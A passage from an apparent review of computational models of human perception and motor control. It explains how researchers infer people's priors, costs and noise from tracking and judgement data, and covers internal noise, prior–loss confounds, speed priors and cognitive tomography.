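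People may give up on a target they can still just see, so that a single control cost no longer fits all the blobs. Suppose that in the worked example B's perceptual variance is 6 and the control cost rises from 2 to 12 for the faintest blob. *L* then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the average delay grows from four steps to six. A researcher who holds the cost at 2 has to attribute the extra delay to estimation. Matching it takes a *K* of 1/5, which implies a perceptual variance of 20 and a σ that is 1.8 times too high. That is about the size of the excess for the faintest blob, though the real gains per frame are far smaller and the timing of the errors would lead the fit to a lower σ. The example still shows that only a large increase in the cost, about sixfold, would produce an excess of this size.

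The obvious test is to give the faintest blob its own control cost while the other five share one. Those five can still determine the action variability, whereas separate costs for all six would confound *K* and *L* again.

Alternatively, the visual system may combine signals over a longer time when contrast is low, which Straub and colleagues support with earlier recordings from the visual cortex of cats and macaques. They suggest that this could affect both sensitivity and control nonlinearly. It could also distort the forced-choice estimates, because the conversion assumes that people combine all 15 frames perfectly. Suppose they combine about four frames' worth of information for an easy blob, in line with Bonnen and colleagues' measurements, and all 15 for the faintest. The ratio of tracking σ to forced-choice σ would then rise by a factor of √(15/4), or 1.9, from the easy blob to the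 faintest, even if people tracked the faintest blob exactly as the model predicts. A change in integration could therefore account for the whole excess even if the tracking model is correct. Repeating the forced-choice test with displays of different lengths at each contrast would show whether it does.

The remaining candidate is what Straub and colleagues call computational uncertainty: the brain's own calculations become less reliable when the input is poor.

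### Noise inside the calculation

In the LQG model, errors enter through the senses and the hand, and the arithmetic in between is perfect. *Internal noise* is random error in the estimate itself. In the simple tracker it enters the first equation as an additional term:

$$\hat{x}_t=(1-K)\,\hat{x}_{t-1}+K\,y_t+\text{internal noise}$$

Todorov's extended model also contains this term. Francesco Damiani and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise* that this term breaks the separation principle even when no noise grows with the signal, so the best control gain depends on how noisy the estimate is.

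A one-off decision shows why. Suppose a person's estimates of the distance to a target would, if calculated perfectly, have a mean of zero and a variance of 3, and that internal noise adds a variance of 1. When the noisy estimate is 4, the perfectly calculated one would be 3 on average, because part of any large estimate is probably noise. The person therefore does best to move as if the distance were 3. Ordinary LQG tracking needs no such discount, because the Kalman filter has already allowed for sensory noise. Internal noise is added after the filter, so the controller has to allow for it with a lower *L*.

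Damiani and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They wrote the expected cost as a function of all the gains and searched for its minimum. In a one-dimensional task, the best control gain shrank as internal noise grew, while the gain from Todorov's method hardly changed. In a simulated reach with one joint, the gains they found produced slower, smoother and less variable movements, and cut the total cost by up to 90% when internal noise made up about a tenth of the total noise. That is a substantial amount of internal noise, because the simulated person's estimate of the hand's position fluctuated by about half the range of the movement. Slight internal noise also breaks the separation principle, but it should lower the gain only slightly.

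Their analysis also shows that, despite the flaw in its derivation, Todorov's method still finds the best gains if there is no internal noise and the procedure has run to convergence. Costs inferred with this method, such as those Schultheis and colleagues inferred, are therefore in doubt mainly when the agent has internal noise.

When tracking a target, a person with noisy calculations and no dislike of effort should close less than the whole estimated distance on each step. This complicates model fitting, because a model without internal noise can reproduce this behaviour only with a control cost.

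### Control gains that fall as the blob gets fainter

*Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports evidence of this kind from people. The programme, published by the Barcelona mathematics research centre CRM, lists Sofia Gil-Rodrigo of Pompeu Fabra University as the presenter. The method estimates the gains directly, without a cost function or the assumption that the person acts optimally. It uses *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between inferring the person's probable estimates under the current parameters and finding the parameters that best fit those estimates. In tests on simulated agents it recovered the parameters with an error below 5%, and it fitted data from several people in under five minutes on a laptop.

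Applied to the 2015 blob-tracking recordings, it found that people's control gains fell as the blob became harder to see. Under the separation principle, *L* should have been the same for every blob. The Kalman gain should have fallen steadily as the blob got fainter, but it did not change in a single direction. According to the abstract, sensory and internal noise probably rise together as the task gets harder.

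This would explain a good deal, because internal noise that rose at low contrast would inflate σ in any model that left it out, most of all for the faintest blob. But the evidence is thin so far, since the abstract gives no values for the gains and the recordings come from only three people.

Estimating both gains freely for each blob could also lead the fit to swap *K* and *L*, because it removes the constraint that distinguished them. Suppose a person's *L* is 1/3 throughout, while their *K* falls from 1/2 for the clear blob to 1/4 for the faint one. If the fit always assigned the faster rate to *K*, it would report a control gain of 1/3 for the clear blob and 1/4 for the faint one, a decline that never happened. The timing of the errors should usually prevent this, and the tests on simulated agents suggest that it did there. Simulating people with a constant *L* at all six contrasts would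 test whether the method ever returns a falling one.

Dividing the noise between the senses and the calculation is harder still. In the simple tracker, both kinds of error enter the estimate at the same point, so a recording reveals only their sum, *K*² times the perceptual variance plus the internal variance. For B, that is 6/9, or 2/3. Someone with the same gains, a perceptual variance of 2 and an internal variance of 4/9 would have the same total and move in the same way. To separate the two, the researcher needs another measurement, such as a forced-choice threshold, or has to assume that the person's gains are the best ones for their noise, which is the assumption the method was designed to avoid. Some of what looks like internal noise may also be consistent error, where a person makes the same mistake in the calculation each time, which a later section discusses.

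Trying less hard to follow a faint target would also lower the control gain. But reduced effort should slow the cursor without adding random error, whereas noisier calculations should also make it wander more than the person's perceptual and motor noise would explain. The existing task could test this at each contrast, with σ scaled from forced choice and σ_m measured on a still target.

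## Telling mistaken beliefs from unusual costs

In the previous section, we assumed that the person knows how the target moves and that the cost of an error grows with the square of the distance. If either assumption is wrong, a researcher can mistake a false belief for an unusual cost. The problem is clearest in a single decision with no movement over time, because we can work out exactly which combinations of beliefs and costs lead to the same action.

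### The product of prior and loss

Suppose a person gets one noisy glimpse *m* of a target and has to point at its position *s*. Their prior *p*(*s*) describes where they expect targets to be. Their loss ℓ(*a*, *s*), which is the cost of a single decision, describes how bad it is to point at *a* when the target is at *s*. The best place to point is

$$a^*(m)=\arg\min_a\int \ell(a,s)\,p(s)\,p(m\mid s)\,ds$$

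The prior and the loss appear in the integral only as a product. If we multiply the prior by any positive function *g*(*s*) and divide the loss by the same function, *g* cancels and the person points at the same place after every glimpse. Rescaling the new prior so that its probabilities add up to one multiplies the integral by a constant, which doesn't change where the person points. The result holds however good the person's eyesight is.

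For example, one person correctly expects the targets to centre on 0 with a variance of 1, but minds errors more when the target is on the left. Their loss is the squared error times *e*^(−*s*/2), so they mind a given error 2.7 times as much when the target is at −1 as at +1. Another person minds all errors equally but wrongly thinks the targets centre on −0.5. Multiplying the first person's prior by *e*^(−*s*/2) gives the second person's prior, so the two always point at the same place.

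Researchers can rule out most such pairs by assuming that the loss depends only on the error *a* − *s* and not on where the target is, but this assumption does not always separate beliefs from costs. Studies of perceptual bias often go further and assume a particular loss, as the next section describes.

### A cautious person and a mistaken one

The *linear-exponential* loss depends only on the error, but it treats the two directions differently:

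$$\ell(a,s)=e^{a-s}-(a-s)-1$$

Pointing 2 units too far right costs 4.4 and pointing 2 units too far left costs 1.1. Someone with this loss should therefore aim to the left of their best estimate. If their belief about the target is Gaussian, the best aim is to the left of its mean by half its variance. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and a glimpse whose error has variance σ², they point at

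$$a^*=\frac{m}{1+\sigma^2}-\frac12\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Someone with an ordinary squared-error loss and a prior of mean μ₀ and variance 1 points at the mean of their belief:

$$a^*=\frac{m}{1+\sigma^2}+\mu_0\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

If μ₀ is −0.5, the two formulas are identical for every glimpse and every σ. When the target gets fainter, the cautious person leaves a wider margin and the mistaken person relies more on their prior, and this changes where they point in the same way. Changing the contrast helped to separate perceptual noise from effort, but it can't distinguish these two people.

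Changing the spread of the targets does help. If the experimenter doubles the target variance to 2 and both people learn this, the cautious person's best aim matches that of a squared-error observer with a prior mean of −1. The mistaken person still has a prior mean of −0.5.

| Variance of targets | Variance of glimpse error | Leftward bias, cautious person | Leftward bias, mistaken person |
|---|---|---|---|
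| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Both people are now less certain after a glimpse, so the cautious one leaves a wider margin. The mistaken one relies less on the prior, so the prior's wrong mean matters less. If their hands were perfectly steady, about 150 trials would be enough for the difference between their biases to reach three standard errors. If they don't learn the new spread, neither bias changes and the experiment can't distinguish them. If the mistaken person also learns the correct mean, their bias disappears, which still distinguishes them from the cautious person.

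This test separates a false belief from an unusual cost, but it cannot show which unusual cost the person has. The person who minds errors more on the left and the cautious person both behave as if their prior mean had moved from −0.5 to −1. As long as the prior and the noise are Gaussian, no experiment of this kind can tell these two people apart. A lopsided distribution of targets would, but the difference in their behaviour would probably be small.

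### Costs and beliefs in a control task

The engineer Rudolf Kalman, who developed the filter used in the tracking models, posed a similar problem for control in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He asked which quadratic costs make a given control law optimal for a given linear system, and found that several different cost matrices can have the same optimal control law.

When a person pushes a cart towards a mark, the state is the cart's position and velocity relative to the mark, so the control law has two gains. The cost matrix has three entries, which weight squared position, squared velocity and the product of position and velocity. The product is positive while the cart moves away from the mark and negative while it comes back, and its total over a journey depends only on where the cart starts and finishes. Its weight can therefore vary within limits without changing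 the best way to push, so no recording of the pushes could reveal it.

Kalman also showed that some control laws are not optimal for any quadratic cost. In the systems he studied, which run in continuous time and have one action, an optimal controller does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. So a researcher who knows the dynamics a controller assumes can test whether it is optimal for some quadratic cost.

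If the person may be wrong about the dynamics, more combinations fit. Suppose someone is trying to hold a cursor on a mark while the computer gives it a random push on every step. The cursor really stays where the push leaves it. The person sees it clearly and wants to minimise squared distance plus *c* times squared movement. If they believe that a fraction *a* of any displacement remains on the next step, their control gain is

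$$L=\frac{aS}{S+c},\qquad S=1+\frac{a^2cS}{S+c}$$

Someone who knows that displacements persist has *a* = 1, and a control cost of 2 gives them a gain of 1/2, as in the earlier example. Someone else thinks the cursor slides a quarter of the way back by itself on each step, so their *a* is 3/4. With a control cost of 8/13, or about 0.62, *S* is 16/13 and *L* is again 1/2. The second person moves just as far as the first because they mind effort much less but expect the cursor to cover part of the distance by itself. A researcher who assumed that the second person understood the cursor would overestimate their control cost by a factor of more than three. A real person might notice that the cursor kept stopping short of where they expected it, but the model doesn't include learning.

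Poor sight usually makes it easier to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual cost, because a belief about the dynamics also changes how a person estimates the cursor's position. If each glimpse has an error variance of 6 and each push a variance of 1, a person who understands how the cursor moves has a Kalman gain of 1/3. A person who expects it to slide back has a gain of about 0.23, because they don't expect it to wander far.

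But if people may also be wrong about the size of the pushes, two people with different beliefs and costs can still behave identically. Suppose someone has the same eyesight as the well-informed person with a control cost of 2, but believes that displacements grow by 10% on each step and that the pushes have a variance of 0.20, and has a control cost of 1.35. The two respond identically to every sequence of glimpses. The researcher can tell them apart by making the cursor fainter. If this doubles the error variance to 12, the well-informed person moves 12.5% of the distance shown by a new glimpse, and the misinformed person moves 14.5%.

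Some estimators in inverse optimal control have been proved *consistent*, meaning that the estimated cost approaches the true cost as data accumulate. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, prove this for a broad class of nonlinear systems, even when the recordings are noisy. However, they take the dynamics as given and estimate only the weights on a known list of cost terms. The noise in their theorem comes from the researcher's measurements and has a known distribution, while the expert whose behaviour they analyse sees the state exactly and understands how it changes. They also have to exclude costs that make every action equally good, since any behaviour is optimal under such a cost.

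A consistent method of this kind can still give the wrong answer about a person with false beliefs. For the person who expects the cursor to slide back, it would converge to a control cost of 2 rather than 0.62, and more data would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong value. The problem gets worse if people may also plan badly, as a later section shows with an impossibility theorem.

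The same objection applies to the evidence that two people who tracked a blob believed it had a velocity it did not have. Those fits assume that the cost depends only on effort and the distance between cursor and target, so they don't allow for a preference for staying ahead of the blob. Such a preference seems less natural than a belief in momentum, which is a reason to favour the belief, but the cursor path alone doesn't rule out the preference. The researcher could stop the display and reward people for accurately predicting the blob's next position. But a considered prediction might draw on different knowledge than the hand movements do.

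### What several noise levels can separate

Varying the contrast cannot expose the cautious person, but it can reveal a dislike of effort. Suppose one person expects targets near 0, with a variance of 1, and another has no expectations but finds long reaches tiring. When the glimpse has an error variance of 1, the first person goes half of the way to where the target appears to be. The second does the same if they give squared effort the same weight as squared error. If higher contrast reduces the error variance to 1/4, the first person goes 80% of the way, because they trust the glimpse more. The second still goes half of the way, because reaching is as tiring as before.

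Wei and Hahn (2024) make the general case for this kind of experiment in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*. They find that when the researcher knows the loss, responses can in principle reveal both the prior and how the senses encode the stimulus. An unknown loss can be confounded with the prior, but responses at several noise levels separate the two. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion and contrasts it with the pessimism of earlier research.

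The examples above show that such a result must depend on which losses the researcher allows. If the loss can vary freely with the position of the target, multiplying the prior by *g* and dividing the loss by it leaves behaviour unchanged at every noise level. Even if the loss can depend only on the error, the linear-exponential case is still a counterexample. This doesn't contradict Wei and Hahn, who say that their guarantee holds under certain, though broad, conditions. But a researcher who relies on several noise levels to separate beliefs from costs must first assume that the subject's loss isn't like the cautious person's.

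Different combinations of prior, likelihood and loss can produce responses that cannot be distinguished in a given experiment, but researchers can check for this before collecting data. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, simulated an observer and searched for others who would respond almost identically in the planned experiment. They found that some designs removed the ambiguity better than others in an interval-timing task, and that the recovered representations were fairly robust in a speed-perception task. The method required losses to be mixtures of upside-down Gaussian curves, and it assumed that observers did not allow for errors in their own movements.

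### One network for many losses

Most loss functions have no formula for the best action, so the researcher has to search for it numerically for every candidate set of parameters. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) avoids these repeated searches by training a neural network once to propose the best action. In each round of training, the program draws random values for the observer's noise, prior and loss parameters, together with a sensation *m*, and the network proposes an action. The program then draws possible target positions from the observer's belief, adds random movement errors to the action, computes the average loss and adjusts the network to reduce it. This training doesn't require knowing the correct action.

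Training the network took ten minutes for each kind of loss. It then returned a nearly optimal action for any parameters in the range, along with the gradients that the No-U-Turn Sampler needs. Drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a session of 60 trials took ten seconds. For squared error, where an exact formula exists, Straub and colleagues found that the network recovered the parameters of 100 simulated observers as well as the formula did.

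In Straub and colleagues' model, where noise follows Weber's law, the data did not determine both the perceptual noise and the width of the prior. The slope of the responses depends on the ratio of the two, and the scatter of the responses mixes perceptual noise with movement noise. Straub and colleagues therefore fixed the perceptual noise at its true value, which a researcher with human data would have to measure separately.

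They then simulated a person who fell short of targets because overshooting cost them about 2.4 times as much as undershooting. The fit could attribute the shortfall to these unequal costs or to a belief that targets were nearby, and the two explanations were strongly correlated in the posterior. Across 100 simulated data sets, fixing either the loss or the prior mean at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

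In a further simulation, Straub and colleagues modelled a person who disliked effort to a degree the researcher did not know. They compared 90 trials at one level of perceptual noise with 45 trials at each of two levels, one twice as noisy as the other. The two-level design gave more precise estimates of both the effort cost and the prior mean, as expected from the reaching example. They recommend such designs whenever it is reasonable to assume that the prior or the cost stays the same across noise levels.

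The method applies to separate trials, where each action is a response to one stimulus. It would need a substantial extension to handle tracking, where an action also affects what the person does next. It also requires a model of perception from which a program can draw samples of the observer's belief.

### What people's costs look like

Straub and colleagues applied the method to one person from each of three earlier experiments, fitting seven kinds of loss. In the first, people threw bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away. The person they analysed overshot near targets and undershot distant ones. The inferred prior mean was close to the real average distance of 2.15 metres, and an asymmetric loss fitted slightly better than the others.

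In the second experiment, people held down a button to slide a virtual puck to a target. The fit could not distinguish between the loss functions and revealed little about the prior. In the third, people were asked to push with forces between 10 and 160 newtons, and the person analysed was quite accurate. The inferred prior mean varied greatly with the assumed loss. The best-fitting loss combined absolute error with an effort cost, and the linear-exponential loss fitted worst. Assuming squared error alone would have produced a definite estimate of the person's belief about forces, but that estimate would have depended on the assumption.

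The same group has since analysed a larger collection of published experiments. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, report that asymmetric losses always fitted better than squared error, and that most of these losses included a cost of effort. In most tasks people's priors matched the real distribution of stimuli well, and people usually relied more on their senses than on their priors.

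If this holds up, many of the biases in such tasks come from what people are trying to avoid rather than from mistaken beliefs. But the result appears only in a conference abstract, which gives no sample sizes and no measure of how much better the asymmetric losses were. It also seems to conflict with the 2024 result for the force task, where a symmetric loss with an effort term was best. The two may agree if the later work counts effort as a source of asymmetry, since effort makes it worse to push too hard than too softly by the same amount.

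### Whether people keep beliefs and costs apart

All these methods assume that a person combines a prior and a cost to choose an action. But someone might instead learn by trial and error which action works best after each sensation, without representing a prior or a cost. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the ambiguity between priors and costs to test this assumption. Prior–cost metamers are different pairs of prior and cost that have the same best policy, just as metamers in colour vision are physically different lights that look the same.

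The experimenters let people learn one pair of prior and cost, then switched to its metamer, a different pair with the same best policy. Someone who had learned the policy by trial and error would have no reason to change it. Someone who had learned the prior and the cost separately would have to revise both, and unless they did so at the same speed, their responses should shift away from the best policy for a while and then return.

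Sohn and Jazayeri tried this in two tasks that researchers had usually explained with Bayesian models. The results supported separate priors and costs when people timed intervals, but not when they adapted to a visuomotor rotation, in which the cursor moves at an angle to the hand. In a task like the second, a researcher could still fit a prior and a cost that reproduce the behaviour. But if the person has only learned a policy, changing the spread of the targets would not produce the prompt, predictable change in bias that separates the cautious person from the mistaken one. The person would keep responding as before until they learned a better policy through practice.

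## Recovering a person's priors from perceptual biases

The metamer experiments suggest that people keep a prior separate from their costs when they time intervals. The easiest way to measure a prior is through single judgements, in which a person sees something once and reports what it was. Their actions don't affect what they see next, so there is no policy to work out, and the problem reduces to one application of Bayes' rule. Because an unknown loss can bias judgements in the same way as a prior, researchers usually assume a loss in advance and then infer the prior from people's systematic errors, or *biases*.

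### A compromise between expectation and sensation

Suppose a person judges how far away a target is. The true distance is *s*, and the distance they sense, *m*, is *s* plus a random error with variance σ². Before looking, they expect distances to centre on μ₀ with a variance of τ². If they want to keep their squared error small, their best estimate is

$$\hat{s}=w\,m+(1-w)\,\mu_0,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

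The weight *w* has the same form as the Kalman gain, with the variance of the person's prior in place of the variance of the prediction. When the person sees well or has a vague prior, *w* is near 1 and they report roughly what they sense. Poorer vision or a firmer prior lowers *w* and moves their reports towards μ₀.

The researcher doesn't know *m*, but can show the same target many times. The judgements then have an average of *ws* + (1 − *w*)μ₀ and a variance of *w*²σ². Suppose a graph of average judgement against true distance has a slope of 0.8, and repeated judgements have a variance of 0.16. The slope gives *w* = 0.8, so the prior variance is *w*/(1 − *w*) = 4 times the perceptual variance. The perceptual variance is 0.16/0.8² = 0.25, so the prior variance is 1. The prior mean is the distance at which the average judgement is correct.

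This calculation assumes that all the scatter comes from perception, but if the person answers by pointing, some of it comes from the hand. If the hand contributes 0.08 of the 0.16 variance, leaving 0.08 for perception, the true perceptual variance is 0.08/0.8² = 0.125 and the true prior variance is 0.5. A researcher who ignores the hand would estimate both variances at twice their true values, and conclude that the person sees worse and expects a wider range of distances than they do. The quality of the fit would not reveal the error, because the wrong values reproduce the slope and the scatter exactly.

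A second contrast level can expose the mistake. In this example, the true prior variance is 0.5 throughout:

| | Clear target | Faint target |
|---|---|---|
| True perceptual variance | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Slope of the judgements | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the judgements | 0.16 | 0.205 |
| Inferred perceptual variance, ignoring the hand | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Inferred prior variance, ignoring the hand | 1 | 0.82 |

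The person's expectations should not depend on the contrast, so the two inferred prior variances should agree. They agree only if the researcher subtracts a motor variance of 0.08 from the scatter at both contrasts. But 1 and 0.82 are so close that separating them by three standard errors would take about 900 judgements at each contrast, even if the researcher knew the slopes exactly.

### The prior for slow speeds

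Low-contrast patterns usually seem to move more slowly than high-contrast ones at the same speed. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this with a prior centred on zero speed, since most things are still or move slowly. A faint pattern gives a noisier measurement, so the prior pulls the estimate further down. The review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* lists many other illusions that the same prior can explain, including contrast's effect on the apparent direction of moving lines and plaids. People also underestimate the speed of things they follow with their eyes. *A Bayesian Model of Perceived Head-Centered Velocity during Smooth Pursuit Eye Movement* proposes that this happens because signals about eye speed are less precise, which gives the prior for rest more influence.

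These explanations assumed the shape of the prior. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, tried to measure it. They point out that bias alone can't reveal the prior, because a strong prior with precise senses can produce the same bias as a weak prior with imprecise senses. They therefore measured both bias and variability, using forced choices, which motor noise hardly affects. Five people, two of whom did not know the purpose of the experiment, watched two striped patches drift for a second, one on each side of a fixation mark, and chose the faster one. The patches differed in speed and contrast, which gave 72 conditions with 80 trials each.

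The method does not require a Gaussian prior. It assumes only that the logarithm of the prior is close to a straight line, with slope *a*, over the range of speeds that a single measurement leaves plausible. The most probable speed given the measurement is then

$$\hat{v}=m+a\,\sigma^2$$

so the bias is *a*σ² and the variance of the estimates is about σ². If slow speeds are more probable, *a* is negative and the bias is downwards.

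For example, let σ² be 0.1 for a clear patch and 0.6 for a faint one, and let *a* be −0.5. The faint patch seems 0.3 slower than it is and the clear patch 0.05 slower, so the faint patch has to move 0.25 faster for the two to look equal. The researcher can measure only this difference. When both patches have the same contrast, their biases cancel, but the steepness of the S-shaped curve gives σ² at that contrast. With σ² known for both patches, *a* is −0.25/(0.6 − 0.1) = −0.5. Repeating this at each speed gives the slope of the log prior there, and adding up the slopes gives the shape of the whole prior.

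In all five people, the recovered prior was highest at the slowest speed and fell steadily, though much more slowly at high speeds than a Gaussian would. The perceptual noise was about the same at all speeds on a roughly logarithmic scale of speed, and it shrank as contrast rose. With 18 free parameters per person, the model fitted nearly as well as separate curves for the 72 conditions, which had 144 parameters in total. The earlier models with Gaussian priors fitted much worse.

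The straight-line assumption causes errors when the prior is narrow. For the person with a slope of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16, Stocker and Simoncelli's formulas would give a perceptual variance of 0.16 instead of 0.25 and a prior variance of 0.8 instead of 1. The error is smaller for a broad prior with a long tail, such as the one they found.

Showing that people really expect slow movement is harder. In *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014) used faint gratings and found that the effect of contrast on perceived speed shrinks at high speeds. Some earlier studies had found that it reverses. Stocker and Simoncelli also saw it shrink, and in some people it vanished at the highest speed. They note that their model could fit a reversal with a prior that rises at high speeds. Such a prior would mean that people expect both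 very slow and very fast movement, which would be strange. A prior flexible enough to fit either result is also difficult to refute with speed comparisons alone.

*But Still It Moves* offers a rival explanation, in which people have learned how speed and contrast go together in natural images. If an experimenter makes the movement less reliable without changing the contrast, a slow-speed prior should make it look slower, whereas a learned link with contrast should not. The slow-speed explanation also assumes that contrast affects noise, which Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026) question in the title of a conference abstract, *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?* If it doesn't, lowering the contrast cannot give the prior more influence in the way the model requires. The slow-speed prior is one explanation for people's steering errors, as a later section describes.

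### Biases away from what people expect

In the examples so far, people err towards what they expect, but they can also err away from it. For instance, they often report nearly horizontal movement as farther from horizontal than it was. This is puzzling if they expect horizontal movement most.

One explanation is *efficient coding*, the idea that the nervous system devotes more of its limited resources to values that occur more often. People would then sense common values more precisely than rare ones. In 2015, Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker built this assumption into a Bayesian observer and showed that the observer's judgements move away from the peak of the prior.

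To see why, let *V*(*s*) be the variance of the perceptual error when the true value is *s*. If errors are small and the person wants to keep their squared error small, their average bias is

$$b(s)=V(s)\,\frac{d\ln p(s)}{ds}+\frac{dV(s)}{ds}$$

The first term is the pull of the prior, which is Stocker and Simoncelli's product of slope and variance. The second pushes judgements towards values that the person senses less precisely. If someone's senses are precise at 4 and imprecise at 6, a true value of 6 will feel like a 5 more often than a true value of 4 will, so when they sense a 5, their best estimate is above 5.

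Under efficient coding, the precision 1/√*V* is proportional to the prior *p*, so *V* is proportional to 1/*p*². Differentiating *V* shows that the second term is exactly −2 times the first, whatever the shape of the prior, so their sum is the first term, the ordinary pull of the prior, with its sign reversed.

If a person's precision varies with the stimulus, a researcher who assumes it is constant can infer a badly wrong prior. For example, if the judgements have a slope of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36, the formulas for the simple observer give a perceptual variance of 0.25 and an impossible prior variance of −1.5. If the researcher keeps the assumption but allows a prior of any shape, they will get a possible but false answer, that the person expects extreme values more than ordinary ones.

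In 2024, Michael Hahn and Wei combined these effects in a single theory that lets the prior and the precision of the senses vary independently, so that a fit can estimate both. They also added a third source of bias, which affects quantities with limits. A proportion, for example, cannot be below 0 or above 1, so when the senses are imprecise near a limit, the best estimates fall some distance inside it.

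Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, applied the theory to people's tendency to overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones. If the senses register proportions on a log-odds scale, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a flat prior, the second term of the bias formula turns 10% into about 14% and 90% into about 86%. In data from 86 people who judged the percentage of black or white dots in a display, the fitted precision was highest near 0 and 1, as this explanation requires. A model with equal precision everywhere could not reproduce the pattern of errors. A strict efficient coding model, in which the precision had to match the prior, also fitted substantially worse than one that estimated the two separately.

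Tong and colleagues then tested the two ideas against each other in a new experiment with 26 people. In most displays, the proportion of dots was near one of two values, equally far above and below one half. If people's senses had adapted their precision to this distribution, their judgements should have shifted away from the two common values. If people had learned the distribution but their senses had not adapted, their judgements should have shifted towards those values. The judgements shifted towards both values, and the fitted prior had a peak near each. Tong and colleagues don't think this rules out efficient coding, because the senses may adapt over longer than one experiment, while expectations adapt quickly.

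Fitting the model to people's choices between gambles gave the same precision near 0 and 1, but the evidence was mixed. In 187,150 choices by 153 people, a model that estimated the precision freely fitted clearly better than one with equal precision. When 75 people priced gambles, the two models fitted about equally well.

All of these fits assume a squared-error loss. A person who minimises absolute error instead will report the median of their belief, and the second term of the bias formula will be three quarters as large. Suppose this person codes efficiently and has a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1. A researcher who wrongly assumes squared error will infer a prior variance of 0.67, and so will overestimate how firm the person's expectations are.

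As the previous section explained, testing people at several levels of perceptual noise can separate the loss from the prior. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (2026) adds that the experimenter does not need to know how much each change of contrast alters the noise, as long as the noise does change. Its guarantee covers losses that depend on some power of the size of the error, so it does not apply to the cautious person of the previous section.

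### Whether a prior carries over to another task

A prior that fits one task well may only summarise the person's habits in that task. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, argue that the broad claim that cognition is Bayesian is hard to falsify, and suggest testing the narrower claim that people explicitly use Bayes' rule in the steps of their thinking. One demanding test is to fit a prior in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another, where habits specific to the first task should not help. Stocker and Simoncelli called for tests like this in 2006, but warned that people may have different speed priors for different parts of the visual field, so a prior's failure to transfer would not necessarily mean that people aren't Bayesian.

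Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, ran such a test with faces. They described each face by two numbers that summarised the main ways a large set of scanned faces differed in shape. A person's prior was a probability distribution over this two-dimensional space, with peaks where faces seemed most familiar. They made no assumption about the number or shape of the peaks. They called the method *cognitive tomography* because it builds a detailed picture from many simple answers, much as a medical scanner does from many X-rays.

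Ten people did two tasks. In one, they said which of two faces was more familiar, and the model observer chose the face with the higher prior probability, with some noise. In the other, they picked the odd one out of three faces, and the model observer computed which two pictures were most probably noisy versions of the same face, with the third showing a different face. In 90% of these trials the three faces were equally different from one another, so only the prior could make one pairing more probable than another.

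The prior can make a model observer more likely to pick a familiar face than an unfamiliar one as the odd one out. Suppose that faces A and B lie in a familiar region, where each has a prior probability of 4 in arbitrary units, and that C has a probability of 1. If C is the odd one out, one face came from the region of A and B and another from the region of C, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. If A is the odd one out, one face came from somewhere between B and C, with a probability of perhaps 2.5, and another came from the region of A, which gives 2.5 × 4 = 10. The same goes for B, so the model observer is more likely to choose A or B than C. In everyday terms, people are good at telling apart faces of a familiar kind.

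The priors differed greatly between people and often had several peaks, but those fitted to the same person in the two tasks were similar. The priors from the familiarity task predicted people's choices of the odd one out as accurately as the priors from the odd-one-out task. Rules that always chose the most familiar face or always chose the least familiar did much worse, sometimes close to chance, so it is unlikely that people treated the two tasks as the same. Replacing each prior with a Gaussian of the same mean and spread also made the predictions worse, so the detailed shape of the priors mattered.

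The predictions were far from perfect, partly because people were not very consistent. When the researchers repeated a trial, people gave the same answer 76% of the time in the familiarity task (chance was 50%) and 62% of the time in the odd-one-out task (chance was 33%). The most consistent people also had the most similar priors across the two tasks, which suggests that random answers account for much of the mismatch. The study tested only ten people on two dimensions of face shape, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion. However, Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024) also report successful transfer in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*. They asked people what they saw in images made of random visual features, used the answers to reconstruct their mental pictures of various concepts, and predicted behaviour in a new task.

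A person who tracks a target needs a model of how things change. In *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*, Török, Nagy and colleagues (2022) extended cognitive tomography from static stimuli such as faces to models of this kind. In their experiment, 25 people pressed one of four keys to match the place where a stimulus appeared. Every other stimulus followed a fixed sequence of four places, and those in between were random, but nobody told the participants this. They practised for eight days, completing 25 blocks of 85 trials each day.

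The researchers assumed that people respond faster to places they expect, and that their average response time depends on the logarithm of the probability they assign to the place. They modelled each person's expectations as a *hidden Markov model*, in which the world moves at random between unseen states and each state makes some places more likely than others. They also estimated the number of states when fitting the model. Unlike Wu and colleagues' model of foraging, this method allows people to be wrong about the task's structure as well as its parameters.

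On the first day, a model that used the true rule, which had eight states, explained none of the variation in response times. A simpler model, in which each place depends only on the one before it, explained about 7%, as much as the fitted models did. Over the following days, most people moved towards the true rule. On the eighth day, at least one person still behaved as if each place depended only on the one before it, while another had learned a model very close to the true one. The fitted model predicted that day's response times better than the true rule did for 24 of the 25 people.

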